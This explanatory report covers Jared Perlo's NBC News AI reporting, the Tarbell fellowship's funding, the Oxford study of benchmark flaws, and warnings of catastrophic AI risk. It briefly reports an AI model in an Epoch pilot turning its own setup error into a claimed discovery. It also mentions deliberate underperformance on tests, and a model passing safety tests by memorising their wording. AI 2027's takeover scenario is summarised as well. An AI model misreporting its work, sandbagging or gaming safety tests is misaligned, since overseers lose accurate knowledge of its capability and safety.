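# Jared Perlo's NBC News reporting on AI safety research and catastrophic risk

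## Who Jared Perlo is and how the Tarbell fellowship works

Jared Perlo is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence for NBC News. He previously worked in policy research, first on health and labor markets and later on AI. Reporters who cover AI have to deal with a long-running dispute over whether advanced AI could do enormous harm, how soon, and how much weight to give the researchers who warn of it. NBC News took Perlo on in 2025, with his salary coming from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains journalists, places them in newsrooms and pays them. Some of Tarbell's donors campaign on the risks of AI, and critics object to the arrangement.

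Three terms come up often in the first argument. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The people most worried about catastrophe tend to expect superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. Skeptics doubt that superintelligence is close, or think talk of extinction distracts people from harms they already suffer.

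The following account is based on other outlets' coverage of Perlo's articles, not the articles' full text, so it cannot include how many sources he quoted or how much space he gave each side. Those outlets credit him by name for only one of the NBC stories discussed here. That story is about flaws in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to score and compare AI models.

### Career before NBC News

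Perlo trained in the history of science and in economics. As an undergraduate he studied History and Science, with a secondary field in global health and health policy. He researched charities working on homelessness in Paris, African-American views of eugenics at Tuskegee University in Alabama, and HIV treatment in Chennai, India. According to Harvard's *Jared Perlo*, a short profile of him as a scholarship holder, he presented the Chennai results at the 2018 International AIDS Conference. He then went to Cambridge for a master's degree in the history and philosophy of science and medicine.

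He holds a second master's, in economics, from the Barcelona School of Economics. In 2022 he joined MIT's Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), known for randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, as a policy associate for health and labor markets. His J-PAL staff biography, *Jared Perlo*, also lists work on COVID vaccination in Boston and a spell at the Global Fund, which finances programs against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

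Perlo turned to AI later. *Jared Perlo*, his contributor profile at Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy, lists technology policy among his subjects at J-PAL. It also lists two later posts, as a Winter Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and as a senior policy analyst at the French Center for AI Security (known by its French initials, CeSIA).

GovAI is a research organization. According to Lawfare's *Markus Anderljung*, a profile of its head of policy, it is based in Oxford and aims to help humanity through the transition to a world with advanced AI. The French center does more open advocacy. Its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), lists in his CV the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal he initiated for international limits on AI, which drew more than 200 signatories, including 12 Nobel laureates. He also lists an official side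 event at the February 2025 Paris AI summit that the center held with GovAI and others, so Perlo's two employers have worked together.

Both organizations treat very large harms from AI as a real possibility. Perlo's job history suggests which debates he knew from the inside, but it is little evidence of what he concluded, because people who work at such institutes disagree about how soon dangerous systems might arrive and how likely extinction is. His profile at Tech Policy Press lists his jobs but not his opinions.

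### NBC's Tarbell fellow

NBC News brought in its Tarbell fellow in September 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical article in a conservative American publication. The network was a late addition. When the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism first invited applications for 2025, it listed twelve host organizations, including TIME, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times, but not NBC News. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, which the center posted on November 12, 2025, confirms the placement by listing NBC News among the previous year's hosts. Neither the article nor the post names the fellow.

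Neither the Examiner nor Tarbell's calls for applicants name Perlo as NBC's Tarbell fellow, so it is unconfirmed whether he held the fellowship. He fits the description, since he covers AI for the network and Tarbell counted experience in AI governance as a plus, but it would be a mistake to credit him with a story merely because NBC's Tarbell fellow wrote it.

### From application to newsroom

Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2022, after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit incubator. The fellowship is its main program. Fellows train for a summer, then work at a newsroom for nine months. The Washington Examiner counted seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. In a September 2025 fundraising appeal, Tarbell said it planned to have 20 in 2026.

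Applicants start with a form that should take less than an hour. For the 2026 intake, according to Opportunities for Africans, candidates sent a CV, short answers and one to three writing samples, then did a timed work task designed to test how they would perform in a newsroom covering AI. Those who advanced had a one-hour interview with Tarbell, then one to three interviews with potential host newsrooms. The current round, for 2027–28, follows the same order at a slower pace. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship* lists an application deadline of November 22, 2026, Tarbell interviews in January and February, newsroom interviews in February and March, and final selection in late March.

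An editor at a host outlet can turn a candidate down, but chooses from a pool that Tarbell has already narrowed. Applicants need a passion for journalism, but newsroom experience, including at student newspapers, is only desirable, according to Mediabistro's *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship*, a job listing for the 2026 intake. Experience in machine learning research or AI governance also counts in a candidate's favor. This makes the program a practical way for someone from a policy institute to enter a national newsroom.

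The training is remote and full-time, with guest lectures and graded assignments. Tarbell called it a ten-week course in 2025 and 2026 and now calls it a three-month program, although the 2027 training lasts nine weeks, from June 7 to August 6. Fellows then meet in person at a separate weeklong summit in August for workshops and talks, and Tarbell covers their travel and lodging.

Fellows work as full members of the reporting staff from September through May. For the 2025 intake, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism was open to funding extensions up to 24 months if both sides wanted one. Under the current terms, an extra year is possible. NBC's first fellow would have reached the end of a standard placement in May 2026. Tarbell reported that by September 2025, 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets.

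### Who pays and who edits

The newsroom gets a fellow as a reporter, and Tarbell pays the salary. Both the pay and the seniority of the people Tarbell hopes to attract have risen quickly from one call for applications to the next.

| Intake | Whom the call addressed | Fellows' pay | Senior fellows' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Early-career journalists | Up to $50,000 | No senior grade in the call |
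| 2026–27 | Early and mid-career journalists | $60,000 to $80,000 | $90,000 to $110,000, for five or more years' experience |
| 2027–28 | Journalists and subject-matter experts | $75,000 to $120,000 | $115,000 to $135,000, for at least seven years' experience |

The stipend for the 2025 intake is a little uncertain. Tarbell gave the maximum as $70,000 in its September 2025 appeal to donors, when that intake's first placements were beginning.

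Host newsrooms edit the fellows' stories. Crosson told the Washington Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy from Tarbell", and according to Tarbell's website, neither it nor its donors have editorial control. The Examiner is hostile to the program but accepts that fellows' stories are fact-checked like everything else their outlets publish. It gives no example of Tarbell commissioning, altering or blocking a story.

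Tarbell still has influence before a fellow writes anything. It picks the candidates whom editors will meet, designs the summer course, and makes one beat cheaper to staff than the others. Tarbell is open about the last of these. In its appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism argued that newsrooms short of money neglect slow subjects such as technical research findings and Chinese policy, and that even an engaged technology desk will favor new models and funding deals. It wants newsrooms to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change. An editor might welcome the extra reporter without sharing any of these goals, but a newsroom with a subsidized AI reporter will probably run more AI stories than it otherwise would.

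### Whom Tarbell has wanted

The best support for the criticism that Tarbell selects for a point of view is its own 2025 call for applicants, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity.) The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism said its ideal applicants wanted a career in journalism and were "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". It also recommended journalism as a neglected path for people who wanted to reduce those risks, and argued that reporters could lead public debate, hold AI companies to account, and build engagement with "specific policy proposals & safety standards".

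About ten months later, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism described ideal applicants for 2026 as "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". The new call omitted the line about a neglected path for people reducing risk and the reference to safety standards, but it still mentioned policy proposals and the accountability of AI companies. Both calls appeared on the same forum, so a change of audience does not explain the difference.

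Notices for general job seekers changed in the same way. A 2025 version on the job board Jobijoba advertised a study group on AI governance and technical fundamentals and a chance to meet experts from leading AI organizations. Graduates were expected to carry an "impact-focused perspective" into newsrooms. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026), published on a business-journalism site, instead describes a course on AI and journalism, a chance to meet leading AI reporters, and graduates who bring "their AI knowledge" with them. The current call is plainer still and seeks people interested in covering artificial intelligence.

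Tarbell gave no reason in these notices for the rewording. It may have wanted a wider range of people, particularly experienced journalists who would object to being recruited for their worries, or it may have wanted the same people but learned to describe them less bluntly. The notices alone don't show which, and a description of an ideal applicant doesn't establish how Tarbell scored applications. The timing matters for NBC News because its fellow was in the 2025 intake and would have applied under the earlier wording.

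The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism says in its entry on the nonprofit job site Idealist that it selects people on "merit and understanding, not ideological alignment", though it adds that some of its programs have priority areas. In its donor appeal, Tarbell says one obstacle to good coverage is journalists' skepticism that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or pose risks to society as a whole. It attributes that skepticism largely to how few journalists have engaged deeply with the evidence. An organization that believes this can select for understanding in good faith and still end up with a group more worried about AI than the average newsroom, because it will tend to see a candidate's doubts as gaps in knowledge.

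Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher who heads the AI testing organization Apollo Research, wrote in a comment on the appeal that several Tarbell journalists had approached him for stories. He said that they had read the paper in question, that their articles contained far fewer factual errors than he was used to, and that their questions were often critical and focused on the limits of the work. His account suggests that Tarbell journalists don't ask safety researchers softer questions, but it needs discounting because he was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time and is the kind of source whom a sympathetic reporter would flatter. His praise is also mostly about preparation and accuracy, and a well-prepared, accurate reporter can still keep returning to the subjects that worry safety researchers most.

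## Doubts about AI capability: the story on flawed benchmarks

In November 2025 Perlo wrote an NBC News story about flaws in the tests that AI companies cite as proof of progress. The AI news site Ben's Bites, which lists the story under his name, writes in its summary that many tests lack clear aims and comparable statistics, "potentially exaggerating AI claims". The story gives readers a reason to trust impressive scores less, which would surprise anyone who expected a reporter from AI policy institutes to play up the technology's power.

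The story covered *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an academic review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, the kind of AI that runs chatbots. The Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, led the work, with contributors from Stanford, Berkeley, the UK government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The review focused on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it does.

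### How the Oxford team reviewed 445 benchmarks

The team started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out irrelevant papers, leaving 522 for 29 human experts to read. The experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one and reported language models' scores on it.

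The experts then answered 21 questions about each paper. They treated a benchmark as four linked parts: a phenomenon someone wants to measure, a task that stands in for it, a metric for scoring the answers, and a claim about what the scores mean. A weakness in any part can make the claim wrong, even if the scoring has no mistakes.

| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Authors define what they want to measure | 78.2% (47.8% of these definitions are contested) |
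| Authors give evidence that the test is valid | 53.4% |
| Test reuses data from an existing benchmark | 42.6% |
| Authors compare models with people | 32.4% |
| Authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Test includes complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The 16% figure matters most for rankings. Suppose one model answers 162 of 200 questions correctly and another answers 166. The second leads by two percentage points, but chance alone would often produce a gap that size between two equally good models. Without an uncertainty estimate, a reader can't tell whether the second model is actually better.

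Bean and colleagues concluded that almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area. With so many areas to check, even a fairly good test can fall short somewhere. A month later, Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news item from the university's AI institute, reported that researchers there had evaluated thousands of benchmarks and said that only 5% could have serious flaws.

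The Oxford percentages are also approximate. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out tests that companies released without going through a conference. More importantly for a story about exaggeration, the team counted weaknesses in test design but did not measure how much they raise or lower a typical score.

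The paper ends with eight recommendations and a checklist. Benchmark designers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative questions, and admit the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for leaked questions, compare models statistically, study the errors models make, and explain why the test is valid. The team doesn't expect every benchmark to meet every item, but asks designers to explain the ones they skip.

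### What a school math test can show

The team uses GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) as its worked example. It consists of word problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic. One might ask how much change a customer gets after buying three notebooks and two pens. The model's short answer counts as right only if it matches the answer key. GSM8K's makers describe it as useful for probing "the informal reasoning ability of large language models".

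A high score on many unfamiliar GSM8K problems is good evidence that a model can do grade school math. Concluding that it can reason in general requires a separate argument, because each problem mixes reading comprehension, logic and arithmetic. Two models could get the same score while one struggles with the reading and the other with the arithmetic. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator to reduce arithmetic errors. Bean and colleagues would build that help into the test, so that scores don't depend on how each tester sets it up.

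Leaked questions cause a different problem, which researchers call contamination. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and that text can include a public test and its answers. The computer scientist Reiter (2025) writes in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that the model may then have seen the answers and simply regurgitate them.

Leaked questions can inflate a model's score. If a share *c* of the questions has leaked and the model remembers all of those answers, and it can solve a share *p* of the rest, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. A model that can solve 70% of fresh problems would score 76% on a test with a fifth of its questions leaked. Real contamination is more complicated, since models can also remember partial answers or closely related material. Scores can also rise without a leak, because developers who keep trying to beat a popular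 test tend to keep techniques that happen to suit it.

One way to check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. When other researchers did this for GSM8K in 2024, models' scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. They recommend keeping some questions private. They also suggest adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find the test in their training data and remove it.

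They criticize GSM8K less harshly than its role in the news coverage suggests. They call it "a generally valid benchmark" for grade school math, and say that contamination has probably contributed to the rise in scores over time. Their stronger objection is to treating those scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

### What the researchers told NBC News

Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the study, used the same example when he spoke to NBC News. Gizmodo's *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds* quotes him describing a first grader who correctly adds two and five. Mahdi asked whether anyone could conclude from this that "a fifth grader has mastered mathematical reasoning", and thought the answer was very likely no.

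Mahdi's image is memorable and makes the gap between a task and a claim easy to see. It also makes the test seem easier than it is, because solving a GSM8K problem takes several steps rather than a single sum. Someone who read only the quotation would think less of GSM8K than the researchers do. Neither Gizmodo nor the technology site Dataconomy, which also quoted Mahdi, reported the finding that the test is generally valid for school math.

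Andrew Bean, the lead author, told NBC News that the common marketing claim of "Ph.D. level intelligence" should be taken with a grain of salt, according to the Dataconomy article *Oxford study finds AI benchmarks often exaggerate model performance* (Gülen, 2025). "We're not sure that those measurements are being done especially well," he said. Bean was questioning the evidence for the claim, which leaves open how able the models are.

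Gülen also relays what two outsiders told NBC News. Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a research organization that tests what advanced AI can do, called the checklist a starting point for researchers who want their tests to be informative. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks. He said AI systems commonly "score high on a benchmark but not actually solve the benchmark's actual goal". His team had just released a benchmark that measures whether AI can do remote work.

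A year earlier, The Markup's *Everyone is judging AI by these tests* (2024) had made a similar case with help from Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI hype. NBC's two known outside sources instead came from organizations that take dangerous AI seriously. They were well qualified to comment, since both build or run AI tests, and they had no obvious reason to defend the companies' scores. But they doubted the measurements, and someone can do that while still expecting very powerful AI. The story is therefore good evidence that Perlo reports skepticism about AI companies' claims, but weaker evidence that he seeks out people who are skeptical of catastrophic risk.

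### Exaggerated ability or unreliable safety tests

Other newsrooms covered the same paper mainly as a story about safety. Booth's (2025) Guardian article, *Hundreds of safety tests for AI models are flawed, say experts*, described the benchmarks as a key safety net and listed the AI Security Institute first among the researchers' employers. Tom's Guide's *AI safety tests are heavily flawed, new study finds* had a similar focus. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* mentioned both safety and performance in its headline but ended by warning that the public might fall into a "false sense of security".

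Computing also mentioned recent cases of harm alongside the study, including false allegations that a Google model made up about a US senator and the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. Readers might care about testing because of such cases, but the Oxford team didn't study them, and its paper doesn't link them to a faulty benchmark.

Quinn departed furthest from the paper in *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks*, describing the whole set as "over 440 AI safety benchmarks". Only about 36 of the benchmarks (8.1%) mainly concerned alignment. Some tests in other categories may also bear on safety, but the largest named category was reasoning, at 18.5%, and tests of reasoning or coding mostly measure ability. Perlo's emphasis on exaggerated claims about AI fits the sample better. Gizmodo took that emphasis too far by telling readers that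 the models are "dumber than you think", which the study didn't test.

The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), warned that poor benchmarks could mislead developers and regulators about "how capable or safe AI systems really are". The release also seems to have started a common error. It said that around half of the benchmarks tried to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them, and Dataconomy and others repeated versions of this claim. The paper itself reports that more than three-quarters of the benchmarks included a definition, and that experts disagree about nearly half of those definitions.

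Both readings are possible because a flawed test can overstate either a model's ability or its safety. A model that has memorized the answers to a math test will look better at math than it is. If a model has learned to refuse the specific wordings in a safety test, it will look safer than it is, since it may still comply when a user phrases a harmful request differently. In both cases, readers mistake familiarity with the test for the quality it was meant to measure.

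Some flaws lower scores. The Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of a model that solves a logic puzzle but loses the point for breaking a complicated formatting rule, so its score understates its ability. The same formatting failure would make a model seem safer on a test of whether it can help with something dangerous, because a low score there is reassuring.

Running a task many times can uncover this kind of error. Bean and colleagues praise an earlier evaluation of dangerous capabilities that did this. The highest scores came from answers that the models rarely gave, so the models could do the tasks but seldom did. An evaluator who ran each task once could easily have judged them incapable.

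### Measurement in late 2026

A year later, models were far stronger, and researchers had begun to test them in ways that address some of the Oxford team's complaints. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of those standards on average.

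The authors count 65% as a failure because an editor or manager would send the work back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. A conventional benchmark with an answer key would probably miss such a mistake. However, Epoch had to drop a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step.

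Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard. The six included the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. One of those two, Claude Fable 5.2, had set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A model could therefore set a benchmark record and still be unable to do Epoch's work to the standard of its staff. However, the tasks come from one small research organization, and a law firm or hospital might see a different gap.

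A combined score can also hide differences between subjects. Lee broke down the same index for the previous generation of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed on software engineering, 164 to 167.

Google researchers tested models for a different weakness, inconsistency. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and asked each one repeatedly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeats and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

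Probability explains part of that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, would answer the same question correctly four times in a row only about 89% of the time. That matters far more to a company that wants to run a process unattended than to someone who can check each answer. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the exam does not show how often models fail at easy questions in general. It also does not suggest that high scores on hard tests are fake. Kelly and colleagues note that the same generation of models has contributed to formally verified mathematics, and they argue that most benchmarks record the best a model can do and miss how often it makes mistakes.

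METR, where Jurkovic worked when he spoke to NBC News, has tried measuring time saved instead of test scores. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Hours are easier to interpret than points on an index, but this was a pilot with a single task. It also compared two AI models with each other, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

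## Warnings of catastrophe: open letters, safety grades and forecasts

NBC News also covered warnings of catastrophic risk from AI, including the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter that campaigners launched at the United Nations on September 22, 2025. Five days later it reported that the United States had rejected international oversight of AI. In December 2025 it covered a report card on AI companies' safety practices from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaigning nonprofit that has donated to the Tarbell Center. Perlo may have written some of these stories, but his byline is unconfirmed.

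Two other prominent warnings are AI 2027, a forecast of how superintelligence might arrive and kill everyone, and FLI's October 2025 statement against superintelligence. Neither has a confirmed connection to NBC News, but both belong to the same debate, involve many of the same people, and drew some of the debate's sharpest criticism, so they help in judging what good coverage would include.

A reporter has to test each kind of warning differently. Signatures on an open letter show who holds a view, but not whether the view is right. Safety grades compare companies on criteria the graders chose. Readers can eventually check a forecast that gives dates against what happened.

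### The call for AI red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and make engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and large-scale manipulation more likely. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The organizers' examples include a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons (a use) and a ban on AI systems copying themselves without human control (a behavior). They endorse none of these examples and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

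More than 300 prominent people have now signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honored researchers in AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, also signed. The list is good evidence that some people inside AI companies are seriously worried about the technology, but it doesn't show how likely any of the dangers are. Nor do all the signatories fully agree with the letter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI hype, wrote in *AI red lines* that he signed although he couldn't "fully endorse the word 'soon'". He also disagreed with the letter's account of what current models do.

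The letter's most obvious weakness is its vagueness. *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, an article in Transformer, a newsletter that is itself a Tarbell project, pointed out that the letter doesn't specify the red lines and that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed it. A year earlier, many of the same people had signed a more specific statement calling for bans on AI systems that replicate themselves, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own, or deliberately do badly on tests. The organizers of the 2025 letter could have proposed these bans as red lines, and probably left them out to attract a wider group of signatories.

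Transformer also thought the letter unlikely to change policy, mainly because of American opposition. Within days Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to centralize control of AI. The organizers respond that red lines are the least that rival governments can agree on, since none of them wants a disaster that crosses borders. They note that the United States and China already agree that AI should not control nuclear launches. That was an easier case, though, because neither country gives up much by keeping people in charge of its missiles, while a limit on developing more capable AI would require both to give up something they want.

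The deadline is less than four weeks away. In July 2026, speakers at a UN conference in Geneva were still warning of a grim future unless governments quickly strengthened global governance, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

NBC's coverage of the American rejection is relevant to judging its balance because it gave readers the position of the letter's most powerful opponent. But Kratsios was objecting to international control of AI, which is a separate question from whether AI could cause a catastrophe. There is no confirmed account of NBC quoting anyone who doubted that danger.

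### The superintelligence statement

FLI's one-sentence letter of October 22, 2025 makes a much more specific demand, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed this letter too, alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported more than 1,000 other signatories on the first day. By early December FLI put the total at over 120,000, including ordinary members of the public, so the larger number is a better measure of the letter's popularity than of expert opinion. Nolan also reported that experts disagree about whether and when superintelligence will arrive.

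FLI released an opinion poll with the letter. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), reported that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads FLI, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure appears to count everyone who did not support unregulated development. That would include people who were unsure or wanted only light regulation, so the 64% is the better measure of support for the letter.

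Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that the letter gave no details of how a moratorium would work and that enforcing one would be very difficult. A government would need to decide which systems count as superintelligent before anyone has built one, then detect forbidden work in other countries. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out those details.

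Later events partly support Alexander. In September 2026 a British member of parliament, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. The letter may not have caused either bill. Ball's objection about enforcement still applies, because introducing a bill is much easier than enforcing it, but his complaint that nobody had offered a concrete proposal is now weaker.

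The computer scientist Stuart Russell defended the letter as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition, safety, better than the second, public support. Developers could prove a system safe and still have to wait for the public to want it, so the letter is a demand for democratic consent as well as for safety.

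### FLI's report cards

About six weeks after the letter, FLI published the winter edition of its AI Safety Index, in which outside experts graded eight AI companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The existential safety category covers whether a company could keep control of AI much smarter than people. Cumming (2025) reported in FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments and Show Structural Weaknesses*, that no company had a robust strategy for doing so.

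The next edition came out in July 2026. Anthropic led both times with the same mediocre grade.

| | Winter 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 35 | 37 |
| Highest grade | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, C+ |
| Second and third places | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both C |
| Bottom of the list | Alibaba Cloud, D- | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all failing |

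The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), a summary of the previous summer's edition, explains that the letters stand for numbers on the American grade-point scale. An A is worth 4.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and an F zero. If the six areas counted equally, a company with a B- in five of them and an F in existential safety would average 2.25, or roughly a C+. An overall grade can therefore look passable even when a company fails the area that matters most to people worried about extinction.

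The graders also considered harms that AI is already causing, which readers could miss because the headline of Fortune's article by Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*, called the whole project an "existential safety index". Scores for current harms fell considerably that winter, partly because of incidents involving ChatGPT, and the reviewers urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among its users. That part of the report could be useful even to readers who dismiss talk of human extinction.

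The American Bazaar, an online news outlet, credits NBC News with Tegmark's remark that the companies got so many low grades only because there are "fewer regulations on AI than on making sandwiches". In FLI's press release he had compared AI companies with restaurants, so NBC seems to have interviewed him rather than copied the release, but he gave it much the same campaign message.

The grades don't prove Tegmark's explanation. Anthropic came first in July 2026 and xAI failed, though both operate in the United States, so company choices clearly matter as well as regulation. Tegmark could reply, plausibly, that binding rules would raise the worst companies to a minimum standard, but the grades can't show what companies would do under different laws.

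The American Bazaar also printed replies from the companies. OpenAI described its investment in safety research and testing, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models advance, and xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". The outlet doesn't credit these replies to NBC, so they aren't evidence that NBC gave the companies a chance to respond. The single quotation doesn't show that NBC failed to do so either, since a writer borrowing one line would naturally pick the joke about sandwiches.

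Russell made a more careful argument in FLI's press release. He wanted companies to show that the yearly risk of losing control of their AI is below one in a hundred million, a standard he took from nuclear reactors. He wrote that they admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three, and can't justify those numbers. One in ten is ten million times his limit. But estimates that nobody can justify are also poor evidence that the true risk is so high. Russell's case depends on his view that a company that might cause a disaster should have to prove that it won't, as the operator of a nuclear plant must.

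Critics of the index mainly question its graders and the evidence they use. Axios noted that FLI has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the seven reviewers in July 2026 share its concerns. Russell, one of those reviewers, had also signed both open letters. Tegmark had signed the red lines call and leads FLI, the institute behind the other letter and the index. The three projects came partly from the same small group, though someone who read about them all within a few months might take them for independent warnings.

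The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and company disclosures, plus a survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey in July 2026, and three of the four received failing grades. Some of their low marks may reflect silence rather than dangerous practices. FLI can fairly answer that outsiders have no reason to trust precautions they can't see, and it openly grades companies on information sharing. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models for others to modify, even though this lets customers add the safety controls they need and lets outsiders examine the models. Customers can also remove controls, which weakens this defense.

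The reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems came close to specified danger thresholds. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new policies, but whether the change deserves a C or a D is a matter of judgment. Readers therefore learn more from a news story that describes the changed commitments than from one that gives only the grades.

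### AI 2027 and its changing dates

The forecast AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee who later signed the red lines call. Alexander, who defended the superintelligence statement, helped with the writing and publicity. He summarized the timetable in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. AI agents would improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they would become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, so that each generation helped build a better one. AI would pass the human level around mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. In one of the scenario's endings, AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers.

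Marcus called the forecast a "work of fiction", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, objected in more detail, arguing that AI was very good at some tasks and poor at others, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. His first point bears directly on the forecast, because an agent that writes excellent code but plans experiments badly can't take over AI research. His second is a weaker objection to the early steps, since an AI company can use agents in its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals, courts or armies to adopt them.

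Kokotajlo and his co-authors later pushed back the dates in their AI 2027 scenario. By January 2026 they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, and they no longer guessed when AI might destroy humanity. Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, but that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

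His remark can be true, because the most likely year for an event is often earlier than the median, the date by which it has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of reaching some milestone in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. The authors had described 2027 as their most likely guess and said that some of them expected a longer wait. But they used the year in their title, and many readers would naturally have taken it as the prediction.

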